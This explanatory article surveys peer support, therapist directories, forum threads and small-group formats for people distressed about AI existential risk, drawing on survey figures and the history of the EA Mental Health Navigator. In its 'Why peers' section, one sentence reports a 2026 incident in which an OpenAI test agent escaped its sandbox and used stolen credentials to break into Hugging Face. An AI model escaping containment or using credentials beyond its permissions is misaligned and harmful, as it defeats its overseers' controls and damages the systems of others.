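# Peer support groups and community mental-health resources for people worried about AI risk

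## Who looks for support, and why they turn to peers

Peer support for AI worries is the help that people who fear a catastrophe from advanced AI give one another through courses, small discussion circles, lists of sympathetic therapists and meetings inside campaign groups. The catastrophe they fear is usually an existential risk (x-risk), meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. They come because of AI risk distress, which is fear, grief, guilt, hopelessness or strain that a person ties to the possibility of an AI catastrophe. It is not a clinical diagnosis, and it can affect people who still work well as well as people who also have clinical depression.

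### The people concerned

Most of what is known about who looks for support concerns people who work on AI risk or want to. The AI safety community consists of the researchers, policy staff, students and volunteers who work to reduce catastrophic risks from AI. Some study how to make AI systems do what their makers intend, and others work on rules for the companies that build them. The community is small. A 2025 estimate put the full-time workforce of self-described AI safety organisations at about 1,100, which is probably an undercount. Organisers of training programmes expected the field to offer 2,000 to 2,500 research fellowships in 2026, many lasting a few months, so a good part of the community is in a temporary position or applying for the next one.

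Much of the AI safety community grew out of effective altruism (EA), a movement whose members try to choose the careers and donations that will do the most good. Many of them now prioritise AI, alongside older causes such as global poverty and factory farming. As a result, several of the services that AI safety people use began as services for EA members in general, and surveys tend to group the two together.

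Some are campaign volunteers in the pause movement, the collective name for organisations such as PauseAI, PauseAI US and Stop AI, which want the development of the most advanced AI halted or banned. A volunteer may have an unrelated day job, and so have no AI safety employer to pay for counselling and no coworkers who share the worry. Neither of the two surveys described below was designed to reach these volunteers.

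Some members of the public with no role in the field also read about AI and cannot stop thinking about it. Nobody knows how many there are, and polls are a poor guide because people can be concerned about AI without being distressed. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, 73% of US adults were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival (38% "very" and 35% "somewhat"). Headlines blur the difference between belief and distress. Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) is about a Politico poll on whether people believe that AI could destroy humanity, which does not measure how frightened they are.

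People who expect an AI catastrophe are not always distressed by it. Whestler, a user of the discussion site LessWrong, asked there about therapy for "thoughts of AI doom" and reported feeling better during periods of deliberately avoiding the topic, although the beliefs stayed the same. Someone replied that some people rate the chance of catastrophe high and have neither depression nor anxiety. Two remarks in a forum thread are weak evidence, but they are a reason not to read 73% as the share of people who need help.

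### Peers and therapists

Peer support is help from people who share the experience. Alcoholics Anonymous is the best-known example. In therapy, the roles are fixed, with a clinician treating a patient. The clinician has training, usually a licence, a professional duty of confidentiality, and the competence to recognise and treat a disorder. Members of a peer group may listen one week and talk the next, and nobody makes diagnoses. The facilitator, who runs the session, is often a volunteer with brief training and no clinical licence.

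That makes peer groups cheap and quick to start, but it also means they cannot prescribe medication or assess how ill someone is. A person who is thinking about suicide needs a crisis line, an emergency service or a doctor first. Peer support and professional treatment can overlap, since some peer groups work through exercises taken from therapy without a therapist present.

### What two surveys found

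The fullest figures come from a 2026 survey by the team of Spencer Greenberg, founder of Clearer Thinking, a website of psychological tools. He presented the results on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to work on large global problems. The survey asked people working on existential risk, AI, animal welfare and effective altruism community-building whether their work caused them psychological difficulty, what kind and how much, and what had helped. Between 60 and 110 people answered each question, as some questions were optional and some people didn't finish. The episode's host gives the sample as about 80 (Rodriguez, 2026, *Spencer Greenberg on staying sane while trying to save the world*). Most respondents were between 25 and 45, and most had spent less than ten years in their field.

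The questionnaire offered a list of difficulties, and the median respondent ticked six.

| Difficulty | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Switching off from work | 68% |
| Imposter syndrome (a secret fear of not being good enough) | 60% |
| Burnout | 59% |
| Guilt | 56% |
| Anxiety or worry | 54% |
| Loneliness or isolation | 32% |
| Hopelessness or depression | 29% |
| Relationship difficulties connected to the work | 28% |
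| Fear of death (their own or other people's) | 22% |

Of the respondents, 52% said these difficulties harmed their effectiveness at least moderately, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. Yet Greenberg reported that very few seemed to have an anxiety disorder or major depression.

Fear of death ranked last among the difficulties in the survey, and only about 9% mentioned it when invited to describe their difficulties in their own words. The top-ranked difficulties would be familiar to a junior doctor or a doctoral student, and people in the field dispute how much of the distress is specific to AI risk. Still, believing the problem is so large can make people feel guilty about resting. One respondent explained that because the need in the world is effectively unlimited, "'I did enough today' almost never arrives".

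Some respondents said their anxiety fell once they began working on the problem, and a couple complained that the survey form had no option for work that had improved their mental health. Frightened people outside the field don't have this source of relief, and the survey did not cover them.

Respondents to Greenberg's survey selected themselves. A questionnaire about psychological strain is likely to attract people who are under strain, though it also misses those who burned out and left. Many respondents work on farm animals or community building, and Greenberg gave no separate rates for people working on AI. Even a random sample of 80 would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points for a figure near 50%, so the gap between burnout at 59% and anxiety at 54% is too small to show that burnout was more common. The survey also had no comparison group. Greenberg was promoting a self-help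 book that came out the same day, though that is no reason to doubt the figures.

A smaller survey covered AI safety alone. An organiser in Australia held 35 interviews of about an hour each with people in Australia and New Zealand who did technical or policy work on AI safety or wanted to. The organiser wanted to learn what held their careers back. Loneliness and self-doubt came up often enough that the organiser added both to the follow-up questionnaire, alongside 15 career barriers. Of the 37 people who described their career stage, 17 worked in the field and 20 hoped to.

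Thirty-six people reported how often they had felt lonely or disconnected while pursuing an AI safety career: 2 said always, 12 often, 12 sometimes, 7 rarely and 3 never. When asked about negative emotions, which the question listed as low confidence, self-doubt and fear of failure, 83% said they felt them at least sometimes. The share who felt lonely or disconnected often or always, 39%, is close to the 32% in Greenberg's survey, although the two questions differ and both samples are small.

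The survey's organiser, who has no training in social science or statistics, warned readers to expect errors. A bigger problem is that the respondents' loneliness and doubt may have ordinary causes. The worst career barriers they reported were a lack of well-paid local jobs and a lack of mentors, and more than half were still trying to enter the field. The survey had no questions about fear of catastrophe, so it documents isolation in the field without showing that distress about AI risk causes it.

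### Why peers

The reason people give most often for turning to peers is shared background knowledge. Loneliness alone does not explain the choice, since a friend or a therapist might do as well. In 2026, a coach who works with AI safety staff described hearing the same complaint repeatedly. Friends lacked the context to see what there was to be anxious about, and this was the problem rather than any disagreement. Attempts to talk either became a twenty-minute explanation of alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), timelines (forecasts of when very capable systems will arrive) and threat models (accounts of how things would go wrong), or prompted immediate reassurance that somebody surely had this under control.

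The coach calls this epistemic asymmetry. The listener doesn't know the facts needed to make sense of the worry, and explaining them takes time and drains the energy that the conversation was supposed to restore. With a therapist, the explanation can fill most of a paid session.

News widens the gap. In July 2026 a test agent built by OpenAI escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. For people already worried about containment, a hypothetical problem had become real. Outside the field, coverage was brief and life went on. Some people also expect to be ridiculed for their worries, and the coach pointed to JD Vance's remark at the Paris AI summit that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future.

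The coach acknowledged the weaknesses of this account. The coach had a professional interest in the problem, knew of no study on the question, reasoned largely by analogy to climate scientists, and heard only from people who had already decided to talk.

In one first-hand account, a newcomer to effective altruism who had been studying AI safety for about a year described trying to tell friends and family what had changed. The explanation sounded like a science-fiction script, and the listeners' expressions went from interest to disbelief to fear for the newcomer. After that, the newcomer softened the words or changed the subject, and felt guilty about it. The friends were planning European holidays, which the newcomer thought was a perfectly reasonable way to live, but the newcomer still felt lonely, as if on a different timeline from everyone else.

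Whestler followed the standard advice to see a therapist and got "nothing but blank looks" in two sessions. One reply recommended a therapist or coach from the community, because the client would not have to convince the helper about AI risk first. Whestler's experience is weak evidence about therapy, however. Whestler tried only one therapist, chosen partly because the preferred ones had no openings, and later wondered whether the silence was just that person's style.

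Even an attentive therapist may choose an unsuitable technique. In cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a structured therapy that uses exercises to change unhelpful patterns of thought and behaviour, therapists often ask anxious clients to weigh the evidence for and against what they fear. This can work well for a client who fears that an unanswered text means a friend no longer likes them. But Greenberg told 80,000 Hours that it is "really unhelpful" for someone who has already thought hard about the evidence on existential risk and concluded that the danger is real.

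Greenberg still thought outsiders could help. He argued that most friends and relatives will respond to how a person feels if they do not have to accept a set of claims first. Saying "I have to think about this all day and it disturbs me" invites sympathy, whereas arguing about the facts tends to push people apart. Rodriguez doubted that this would work with everyone she knew, and guessed that some would think she was "kind of insane". The survey gives Greenberg some support. People who had tried therapy, medication or talking to friends and family were especially likely to say it had helped them most. The published results do not show whether those friends or therapists knew anything about AI.

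Shared knowledge does not guarantee comfort. Therapists who treat people in the field told Rodriguez that some clients' close friendships had become strained by disagreements over whether superintelligent AI is two years away or twenty, or whether it is acceptable to take a safety job at a leading AI company. If one friend thinks the other is helping to bring about the catastrophe, their shared background makes the conversation harder. Many respondents to Greenberg's survey advised newcomers to keep relationships outside the community, partly for the relief of talking about something else. The case for turning to peers is therefore narrower than it first seems. Peers don't need the worry explained to them and are unlikely to laugh at it, which may be what a person needs to start talking at all.

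### The forms of support

The help on offer takes these main forms:

- Navigators and lists of therapists. A navigator is a person or website that helps someone find suitable mental-health care but does not provide it.
- Reading lists, forum threads and small circles among people in the field. One such list, *Mental Health and the Alignment Problem*, updated in April 2023, gathers community members' reflections and advice, with summaries.
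- A peer-led course in CBT, in which groups practise the exercises together without a therapist.
- Support inside the pause movement, for people who campaign.
- Sharing circles, in which each person speaks in turn, uninterrupted, and nobody debates or gives advice. Climate groups run these too, along with climate cafés, informal meetings where people talk about their feelings on climate change with no speaker and no call to action.

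## Navigators and lists of therapists

Finding a therapist with some understanding of worries about AI is hard for someone who is anxious or exhausted. Since 2019, volunteers in effective altruism (EA) have tried to make the search easier through the EA Mental Health Navigator. It began as a public list of providers and a volunteer who would search on a person's behalf, but only the list remains. The volunteers built it for EA members with any mental-health problem and have not published separate figures for people distressed about AI.

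### The survey behind the Navigator

The idea came out of the 2018 EA Mental Health Survey, which Danica Wilbanks, a psychology graduate, ran with help from EA members in Spain. Of the 303 respondents, 191 said they needed mental-health care, and 48% of those were not getting the care they needed. About 90 people, or 30% of all respondents, thought they could benefit from a navigator, and about 38% said useful information about services was moderately to very hard to find.

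These percentages cannot be applied to the whole movement. In *EA Mental Health Survey Results and Analysis*, Nuño Sempere (2019) reported that 45% of respondents had a diagnosed mental disorder, while the general rate was at most about 25% in the countries he compared. The data could not show whether EA attracts people with mental disorders or the survey did.

Sempere still concluded that telling EA members about existing services looked more promising than providing therapy directly. A list is cheap to make, and plenty of material was already online for people who knew where to look. His numerical evidence was weaker. Among respondents who had a mental illness or thought they did, those who found information very easy to find lost about two fewer hours of work a fortnight than those in the middle of the scale. That gap could easily be due to chance, and Sempere suspected that people with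 milder illnesses found searching easier.

He also heard an objection to doing anything more ambitious. Someone on the edge of the movement told him the idea of EA providing mental-health care was creepy, and used the word "cult". A service that refers people to outside professionals is less open to that complaint than one that treats them itself.

### A table and a volunteer

Wilbanks started the Navigator as a pilot in October 2019. It included a public table of therapists, psychiatrists and coaches whom EA members had found helpful. In *Mental health resource recommendations*, Wilbanks invited people to suggest names anonymously and planned to use the format of another EA member's list for the San Francisco Bay Area.

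The table grew into a searchable database that users could sort by location, cost, specialty, average rating and whether a provider was taking new clients. They could also read reviews by other EA members. The Mental Health Navigator added booking links and email addresses so that people could arrange a first appointment without phoning. One filter picked out providers who work with "Effective Altruists". Emily Jennings, who took over the Navigator in 2021, reported that six respondents to a later survey had trouble finding a therapist who accepted EA values or whom they could trust. She said some had met therapists who treated the wish to do as much good as possible as pathological.

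The Mental Health Navigator has a table of providers, and volunteers later built a data bank of free and low-cost help, such as workbooks, apps and local charities. By September 2023, the table listed 92 providers and had about 141 visitors a month, and the data bank had 260 entries.

The pilot also offered consultations with Wilbanks. Clients met with Wilbanks to discuss what they needed, for instance a therapist in a certain region who offered CBT for under $100 a session. Wilbanks then looked for matches, considering insurance where relevant, and sent back a list of options. Clients were responsible for contacting providers themselves. The original plan also included a step-by-step action plan and weekly check-ins, but the Mental Health Navigator account of how consultations ran in practice ends with the list.

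Wilbanks was not a licensed psychologist and did not offer therapy. Wilbanks had training in suicide prevention and in Mental Health First Aid, a short course that teaches laypeople to recognise distress and direct people towards help.

In about two years, 26 people contacted the service and six of them filled in a feedback form. On a scale from 1 (not at all helpful) to 5 (very helpful), one person rated it 5, four rated it 4 and one rated it 3. Four said it had helped them find resources or information. The other two had wanted only general information, or their situation had changed and they no longer needed what Wilbanks found.

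That is encouraging, but 20 of the 26 left no feedback, and satisfied clients may have been more likely to reply. A better measure would be how many people got the care they were looking for. A Canadian navigator programme that Wilbanks cited when proposing the pilot tracked this and found that 70% of its roughly 300 clients had reached the services it referred them to. The EA pilot published no equivalent figure.

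### The 2021 survey

A second survey asked EA members who were struggling with their mental health what obstacles they faced. *2021 EA Mental Health Survey Results* (Jennings, Wilbanks and colleagues, 2022) reports on 352 responses. Of the 342 people who answered the question about finding useful information on services, 55% said this was at least moderately challenging, 27% found it easy and the rest had not looked. Money and stigma were less common problems, with 28% having financial difficulties at least sometimes because of their care and 17% saying that stigma held them back at least moderately.

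Because the second survey targeted people in difficulty, its higher figure (55%, compared with 38% in the first) does not mean that the search had become harder.

About three quarters of respondents had already tried psychotherapy, and many of them were probably looking for a better therapist. In their comments, people said that they could not tell whether a therapist was helpful until they had spent considerable time in sessions, and that the system was hard to navigate when they were at a low point. Some wanted therapists whom others in EA had recommended. These responses support the idea of a table of therapists with reviews.

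The survey results were less favorable for the Navigator itself. Two years after the launch, only 27% of respondents had heard of it, and most rated their chance of using it near the middle of a seven-point scale. Jennings, who was running the Navigator by then, wrote up the results, and some people thought the questions about the service looked like advertising for it.

The survey found little distress about AI risk. Of 322 respondents, between one and seven wrote in "existential dread" as something they could use support with, while about 200 ticked anxiety and about 200 ticked depression. There was no box for dread, and some who ticked anxiety may have been anxious about AI, so the number distressed about AI could be much higher. Still, the responses don't suggest that AI was the main reason EA members wanted help in 2021.

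### Why the one-to-one service closed

Wilbanks had found it hard to search for help in countries with unfamiliar health systems and languages, and wanted a network of navigators around the world to share the work. In October 2021 the EA Infrastructure Fund, which funds projects that support the EA community, paid for a part-time project manager to build the network over six months, according to the Mental Health Navigator (2021). Jennings took the job and recruited 19 volunteers, including six for consultations.

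Demand was growing too. The service helped 13 people in the months after October 2021, half as many as in the previous two years, which was already more than one person could handle. But the six new navigators had not yet begun when the service closed to clients on 9 February 2022. As the Mental Health Navigator (2022) explained, the consultations involved private information about people in many countries, and the organisers needed a more secure system that complied with data-protection law everywhere they worked. The service also had no legal organisation behind it. Everything was in the project manager's name, so an unhappy client could have sued Jennings or a volunteer personally.

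The organisers hoped to reopen by the autumn of 2022. In January 2023 the service, renamed the Advisory Service, was still closed to new applicants while it worked through a waiting list. It had reopened to everyone by September 2023. A month later the Navigator became a registered charity in the UK and took MentNav as its working name.

Registration solved the liability problem, but the organisers' legal advice restricted Advisory Service volunteers to people based in the UK. That ruled out the worldwide network the grant was meant to fund.

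The service closed permanently in early 2024, the Mental Health Navigator reported in October 2025. Most of the volunteers had taken new jobs and no longer had time, and recruiting and training each replacement cost £400 to £500, which the charity could not afford. Jennings could not run the service alone because of personal events. The organisers notified the people who had appointments or were partway through getting help. In the two years since February 2022, the service had been open to newcomers for only a few months.

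In the financial year to 31 October 2024, the charity had an income of £2,523 and spent £2,177, according to the Charity Commission's *Charity overview Mental Health Navigator CIO*. That income would have trained five or six volunteers, with almost nothing left for the website, and the charity would have had to pay for training again whenever one of them found a new job. The service depended on unpaid people with limited time, and it had no money to replace them when they became unavailable. Little in this history suggests that clients disliked talking to a navigator.

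### The two sites since 2025

For most of 2024, the Navigator's website changed little apart from new entries in the tables, while two of the three trustees were going through personal crises. In October 2025, the organisers split the Navigator in two.

MentNav is now a general service with no special connection to EA. It keeps the data bank of free and low-cost resources, which anyone can search. Its volunteers had often wondered what would make an app or a community centre "EA-specific", and the organisers had come to think that the most useful help often wasn't specific to EA. They gave the example of someone in Oxford who has been sexually assaulted, for whom a local charity with free counselling and support groups may be the best option.

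The EA provider table moved to a separate site, whose address still includes the EA Mental Health Navigator's name. Julia Wise, who had advised the project from the start and managed the table once before, took it over. The site now has separate tables for mental-health providers and coaches, and a page of resources by EA members. Listing coaches separately helps newcomers because a coach may have no clinical training.

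OpenCharities' *Mental Health Navigator CIO* shows that MentNav was still a registered charity in June 2026, with Jennings and one other trustee. It offers a website but no one to talk to, and the organisers do not plan to bring back the Advisory Service. Wise's tables were online at the time of the split. Fees and openings change from month to month, so users of either site need to confirm them with the provider.

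### The Psychiat-List and other lists

The Navigator's table had several predecessors. Wissemann (2018) compiled one of them, *Coaches and therapists in the effective altruism & rationality sphere*, after someone asked for a directory on Facebook. It listed coaches and therapists who belonged to EA or the rationalist community, as well as outsiders whom members recommended. The rationalist community overlaps with EA, is interested in clear reasoning, and gathers around sites such as LessWrong.

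The best known of these lists is the Psychiat-List, from the psychiatrist Scott Alexander's blog Slate Star Codex. He had once asked readers to name good therapists in a post, *Getting A Therapist*, and received replies for the Bay Area and New York. Readers kept asking him for recommendations, but he felt that recommending his own practice would be a conflict of interest, and he didn't know many people outside it.

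In January 2019, Alexander put up a page of professionals with whom rationalists had had good experiences. In the announcement, which also went out on the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2019), he said he had "blatantly copied" most of it from another community member's list. The list was initially short and mostly limited to the Bay Area. He asked readers to add names from other cities and to report good or bad experiences so that he could change a provider's status.

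The Psychiat-List and the Navigator's table both list therapists whom strangers with similar concerns have tried and recommended. Alexander never offered volunteers to search on a user's behalf, so he had no service to staff and no consultation records to protect. The Navigator's table could be filtered by more criteria. In *Resources on mental health and finding a therapist*, Lynette Bye, who later became a MentNav trustee, called it the best resource for finding a therapist likely to suit EA members and disclosed that she had helped set up the database. Neither list was designed around AI, so someone distressed about AI risk has to guess that a therapist liked by EA members or rationalists will probably have heard of the subject, and then ask.

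### Using a list

People can consult a list of therapists at any hour, without waiting or having to explain their troubles to a volunteer. This probably accounts for some of the difference between the table's 141 visitors a month and the 26 enquiries Wilbanks received in two years, although many of the visitors may have left without contacting anybody.

Users' options depended on where they lived. In early 2023 most of the listed providers were in the United States or the UK, and only a handful accepted insurance. One user complained that there was no sensible way to filter for therapists under $100 an hour. Online sessions do not fully solve the location problem, because a therapist's licence often covers only one state or country.

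Users also had to check providers themselves. The Navigator's volunteers vetted the books and apps in the data bank, partly to keep out pseudoscientific remedies, but they left recommendations of therapists unedited because they wanted people to review providers freely. Providers could also add themselves through a form, on which MentNav told them that their entry would become public as soon as they submitted it. The organisers forbade providers from reviewing themselves and discouraged them from asking clients for reviews. However, a listing did not prove that a provider had a valid licence, which a client can usually check with the licensing body in a few minutes.

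Reviews by like-minded people are useful, but each describes one person's experience. On the Bay Area list that Wilbanks took as a model, one friend of the compiler had a very good experience with a psychiatrist whom another friend disliked, apparently because the psychiatrist thought this friend was focusing on the wrong problems and resisted spending time on the ones the friend wanted to work on. A contributor to the same list wrote that about nine appointments with a therapist "got almost nowhere", but that she might well suit someone else. The contributor also noted that three therapists had turned down requests for an appointment and one had never replied, and a person in a bad state may give up well before the fourth attempt.

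Such lists also go out of date quickly. The compiler of that one moved away from the Bay Area, and more than three years later added a warning at the top that the suggestions were very out of date. The first psychiatrist on it was closing his practice. Merging old lists into new ones is also awkward. When Wilbanks asked to reuse this one, the compiler was happy to share the names but hesitated to share the comments, because people had given them in confidence and asking them all again was impractical.

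The biggest gap is that nobody follows up with people seeking help. In a UK pilot by the charity Mental Health UK, people saw their navigator four times on average, over periods ranging from a couple of weeks to more than a year, according to the Tavistock Institute's *I needed that level of support*. Each navigator had about 31 clients a month, helped them with benefit claims, housing and access to further support, and sometimes met them at home. Mental Health UK's *A helping hand* credits navigators with getting people to medication reviews and making them less isolated, based on interviews and survey responses. Those clients often had more severe problems than a typical EA member, so the results may not carry over. But a second appointment with a navigator, unlike a list of therapists, could help someone who sends two emails to therapists, hears nothing and stops looking.

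The Navigator's organisers think the loss of the volunteers matters less than it once would have. In their October 2025 update, they argued that chatbots were increasingly useful for finding mental-health resources and that the tables were now easy to filter without help. They acknowledged that an EA-friendly listener might have been a "validating presence", but an Advisory Service volunteer would ultimately point people to a crisis line, a helpline, a "warmline" for people who just need someone to listen, or a resource already on the website. They also considered building a virtual agent to guide visitors but were not convinced it would help.

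The organisers are probably right that chatbots can do much of the searching. A chatbot can explain, in the client's own language, how to get a referral in Germany or what a psychiatrist does that a psychologist doesn't. Questions like these had slowed Wilbanks down. However, the organisers did not test chatbots against volunteers, and they were writing after the volunteers had gone. A chatbot is also a poor source on whether a particular therapist has an opening this month, or how that therapist reacted the last time a client brought up AI. Some people distressed about AI will not want to discuss it with a chatbot.

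## Reading lists, forum threads and small circles among people in the field

People who have not found a therapist, or do not want one, can read what others in the AI safety community have written about the same worry, ask strangers on a forum, or set up a weekly call with a few acquaintances. None of this needs an organisation, and almost all of it is free. These activities leave few records, so the evidence is mostly what organisers and users wrote about their own experience, and nobody tracked how they fared afterwards.

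### The 2023 compilation

In April 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic writers on AI risk, published a half-joking LessWrong post that treated human survival as unlikely and advised readers to aim for a dignified failure. Many readers answered with posts about how they coped. Chris Scammell and a user called DivineMango published a collection of these posts, *Mental Health and the Alignment Problem*, the same month and expanded it a year later.

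Most of the compilation summarizes essays on what attitude to take, and the essays disagree. Anna Salamon argued that AI is an emergency, but not one that most people can help with by burning themselves out. Duncan Sabien suggested that people judge themselves by whether they did their best, whatever the outcome. Jeffrey Ladish preferred the image of a losing card player looking for the few draws that could still win. Valentine told frightened readers to get out, arguing that much of the AI discussion on LessWrong was an addictive way of covering up pain with thought.

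In one essay, Justis tried to ease the fear by comparing a 2% chance of an AI apocalypse with the lifetime odds of dying in a car crash (about 1%) or of cancer (about 14%), and pointed out that people have children and make plans despite such risks. The compilers warned that the argument works only if the near-term risk is fairly small, and their rough guess at the limit was 40%.

The part after the essays covers practices, including meditation, deliberate grieving and a technique for noticing feelings in the body. It also includes "Dark Arts", ways of deceiving oneself on purpose, which the compilers did not recommend for everyone. The last part names eight therapists and twelve coaches. Five of the therapists gave prices, from $100 to $150 a session, while the coaches' prices ranged from free to $500. The compilers took nearly all the names from the Mental Health Navigator's table and screened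 them for familiarity with alignment, so readers had less to guess about than with the table itself. They told anyone with serious difficulties to see a therapist rather than a coach.

Scammell and DivineMango wrote for people who already believe that superintelligent AI is coming and that "we" have a duty to align it. They hoped readers could reach a wellbeing that would last even if the chance of success fell to zero. Several commenters objected to the premise. One called it a hotly debated conjecture. Another thought the compilers made advanced AI sound inevitable, and suggested joining the people who want to stop it. The compilation also assumes much familiarity with LessWrong culture, and even includes a chapter guide to Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction. It may leave people who are new to the subject more worried than before.

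The compilers did not choose between the essays, because an approach that is great for one person may be bad for another. That is fair, but it leaves an anxious reader a lot to sort through. One commenter would have arranged the page by problem, so people could look up what they were feeling and find two posts about it.

The longest argument in the comments was over "heroic responsibility", the idea that a person should treat an outcome as theirs to secure and accept no excuse for failing. The compilers recommended posts about it to people who feel helpless, but warned that others might crumble under the pressure. One commenter who had tried to take the idea seriously came to feel personally at fault for everything bad that happened, including the possible destruction of the world. The commenter thought the idea contradicted ordinary therapeutic advice about guilt and did not belong in a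 guide to good mental health. Others replied that people can take charge of problems they did not cause. Both sides may be describing their own experience accurately, but more than half of the respondents to Greenberg's survey reported guilt, and readers who feel the same have good reason to skip those posts.

Readers' comments also kept the page up to date for a while. Someone asked what the therapists cost, and the compilers added all the prices they could find. Igor Ivanov, a therapist in the UK, wrote that he had clients working on AI safety, and the compilers added him. But the open comments also let one person argue, under a page meant for frightened people, that a future AI might inflict something worse than death, and others joined in.

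The compilers have published no new edition since April 2023, and the directory is the part most out of date. On the day of that update, one therapist was already fully booked, a meditation coach was on indefinite leave and one coach's free sessions were waiting for funding. The prices are now more than three years old. Some of the larger entries still point to resources that exist. The Navigator's table is available on its new site, and Rethink Wellbeing, which had just finished a pilot of its peer-support programme at the time of the update, was still running groups in 2026.

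The essays have aged better, though not perfectly. The compilers told readers to start with a short guide by Ruby, a LessWrong user, who advised people to think for themselves, be gentle with themselves and avoid rash acts. Three years later, in *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom*, Ruby stood by this advice but called it "not really a full answer" to expecting the loss of everything one values within a decade or two. The compilation predates that later guide. People still share the compilation, and in August 2026 one writer on AI safety recommended it as a useful snapshot but reminded readers of its date.

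### Asking a forum

Someone with a particular question can post it on LessWrong or the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site. Replies arrive over hours or days from whoever is reading, and stay online for others with the same worry. News can prompt such posts, as in February 2023, when an EA Forum user asked for help because Microsoft's Bing chatbot had made them anxious about AI.

A thread from August 2023, *An appeal to people who are smarter than me*, is a good example of the replies people get. The writer produced web content for a living and first worried that ChatGPT would take her job. Her company held a meeting to reassure staff that people would keep leading the work "for now", which did not comfort her much. She decided to learn more, and soon heard Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field who had just left Google, and then Yudkowsky on a podcast. By then her fear of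 losing her job had become a fear of dying.

One forum poster spent a month looking for a calm expert consensus on AI risk and did not find one. Some researchers gave humanity a few years, the median estimate of extinction risk in a survey of machine-learning researchers was around 5%, and a group of forecasters with strong track records put it below 1%. She compared this to getting diagnoses from about 30 doctors. By then she was spending every free moment searching for more estimates. Friends and family thought her worry was ridiculous, and she had worried them with other worst cases before. She could see no way to help, and she found it hard to save money or look for a job she liked. She asked the forum's members how worried they were and how they lived with it.

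Many replies began with reassurance. People said they had been through something similar, and one said they had felt overwhelmed for about a week before it passed. Several offered to talk privately.

Others argued about the danger itself. A person with a master's degree in machine learning thought that AI was developing quite differently from the scenarios that had frightened her, that pessimists tended to reinforce one another, and that humans might also die out from supervolcanoes. Another member objected that the supervolcano risk was under one in 10,000 this century, and they and others then debated what kind of probability each figure was. This kind of discussion was normal for the forum, but it didn't obviously help someone who had asked how to cope.

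The practical advice was better. One person suggested setting aside a fixed time each day for reading about AI and spending the rest of the day with friends who were good at distracting her. She had read compulsively about the invasion of Ukraine and had found it calming to replace general dread with narrow questions, such as which events would come before a nuclear strike. Another suggested telling friends "I'm not sure how to think about this" instead of announcing that everyone was about to die, much as Greenberg advises. Others mentioned mindfulness, breaks from the internet, and planning for retirement anyway. One commenter recommended paying for GPT-4 to see how soon it made embarrassing mistakes, but that kind of reassurance lasts only until the next model is released and won't help someone who finds the thread now.

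Three people responded to her remark that she had nothing to contribute. They said AI safety organisations need writers, and one, a former teacher who had moved into the field, offered to bet on finding a position that suited her. She emailed another of them, who had suggested a career conversation. Some respondents to Greenberg's survey reported that work relieved their anxiety, but someone who works on the 80,000 Hours job board warned her that being closer to the problem might make the stress worse.

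Someone also referred her to the 2023 compilation and told her not to be afraid of seeking help if she developed serious mental-health problems. The only other reply that mentioned therapy came from a member who was familiar with the AI debate but unpersuaded by it, and who compared her post to walking into a Bible study with doubts about God and a fear of hell. The member wrote that people join the forum partly because they find certain arguments convincing, and that those who don't tend to stay out of discussions about AI. After years of reading the debates, the member had found that the pessimists knew nothing the member didn't and mostly found different arguments persuasive. The member suggested that a good therapist might help her with repetitive thoughts and feelings of helplessness, whatever she concluded about the risk.

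The writer thanked everyone, said the replies had helped her think the issue through "a bit more", and planned to stay on the forum. The thread doesn't show whether she slept better or stopped searching. Staying could have given her the company she lacked at home, or it could have kept exposing her to new estimates.

Her thread went better than it might have. The replies depend on who is online that day, and nobody is responsible for checking on the person a week later. Posts are also public, so colleagues or future employers may read them. Whestler, the LessWrong user who asked about therapy, got useful replies too, but threads that drew only two comments are harder to notice, so the well-known ones probably make forums seem more helpful than they are.

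Some posts on the subject describe people's feelings rather than ask for help. In March 2026 a parent in the EA community published an essay on feelings about the end of the world, after a conversation about how unnatural it can be never to discuss them. It describes how friends and acquaintances reacted to the prospect of very fast AI progress. One compared it to crossing a high glass bridge, where he mostly looks ahead and everything is normal, but sometimes he looks down. Another had a couple of months of low mood. A friend who thought catastrophe likely kept calm by deliberately thinking "we will win". Some felt cut off from everyone who did not take the danger seriously, and others might feel little at all.

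The parent feared that their young son would not live to grow up, and it seemed unsafe to dwell on this for long. According to the essay, readers may look away because their duty is to improve the world, not to feel its sadness. Much of the advice in the compilation differs, coming close to defining being okay as facing reality directly. A father who lectures on global catastrophes replied that he had the same thought daily but it didn't trouble him much, and a third person found his comment validating. The essay describes one person's circle, so it can't show how common these reactions are. But a few different examples may be enough to reassure readers who suspect they are feeling the wrong thing.

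### Microsolidarity crews

A forum can't offer the same listeners every week. One attempt to provide them in EA came from microsolidarity, a way of building communities out of very small groups. According to Second Renaissance's *Microsolidarity*, Richard D. Bartlett proposed it in late 2018 as a form of mutual aid in which people work on their own development in good company. The same source lists its aims as giving people a sense of belonging and supporting them in work they find meaningful. The basic unit is the crew, a handful of people who meet regularly.

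In *experimenting with microsolidarity crews*, Jarred Filmer describes coming across the idea in 2020 and spending about six months trying it with effective altruists and rationalists. He looked for likely members at online conferences and in the introductions channels of chat groups, then called each of them one-to-one. When three people seemed likely to get on, he put them in a group chat with himself and found a weekly meeting time. He tried to build each crew around a shared interest, such as AI safety or wellbeing, and to include people who were comfortable saying how something made them feel. He never put more than one person he already knew offline into a crew.

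A crew met by video for 90 minutes a week over six weeks. The first session was for introductions. In each of the next four, one member brought a problem and had the whole session to themselves, in a format called a case clinic. EA Crews, a website of templates that Filmer later put together, sets out the timing:

1. The member describes the problem for 20 minutes, and the others give no advice or reactions.
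2. Everyone sits quietly for five minutes.
3. The others spend 20 minutes reflecting back what they heard and how it affected them, still without advice.
4. The member responds, and an open conversation follows in which advice is allowed.

Filmer thought the third step mattered most. He argued that in ordinary conversation people feel they have no right to talk about themselves for 20 minutes, and that listeners remember only the last few sentences or hurry to give advice because the problem makes them uncomfortable. A listener in a crew might instead say that part of the story made them angry on the speaker's behalf and that they were grateful to have heard it, which lets the speaker know that the others understood.

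In the last session, members spend ten minutes looking back on each case. EA Crews' *Retro Template* says it is fine if nothing has changed.

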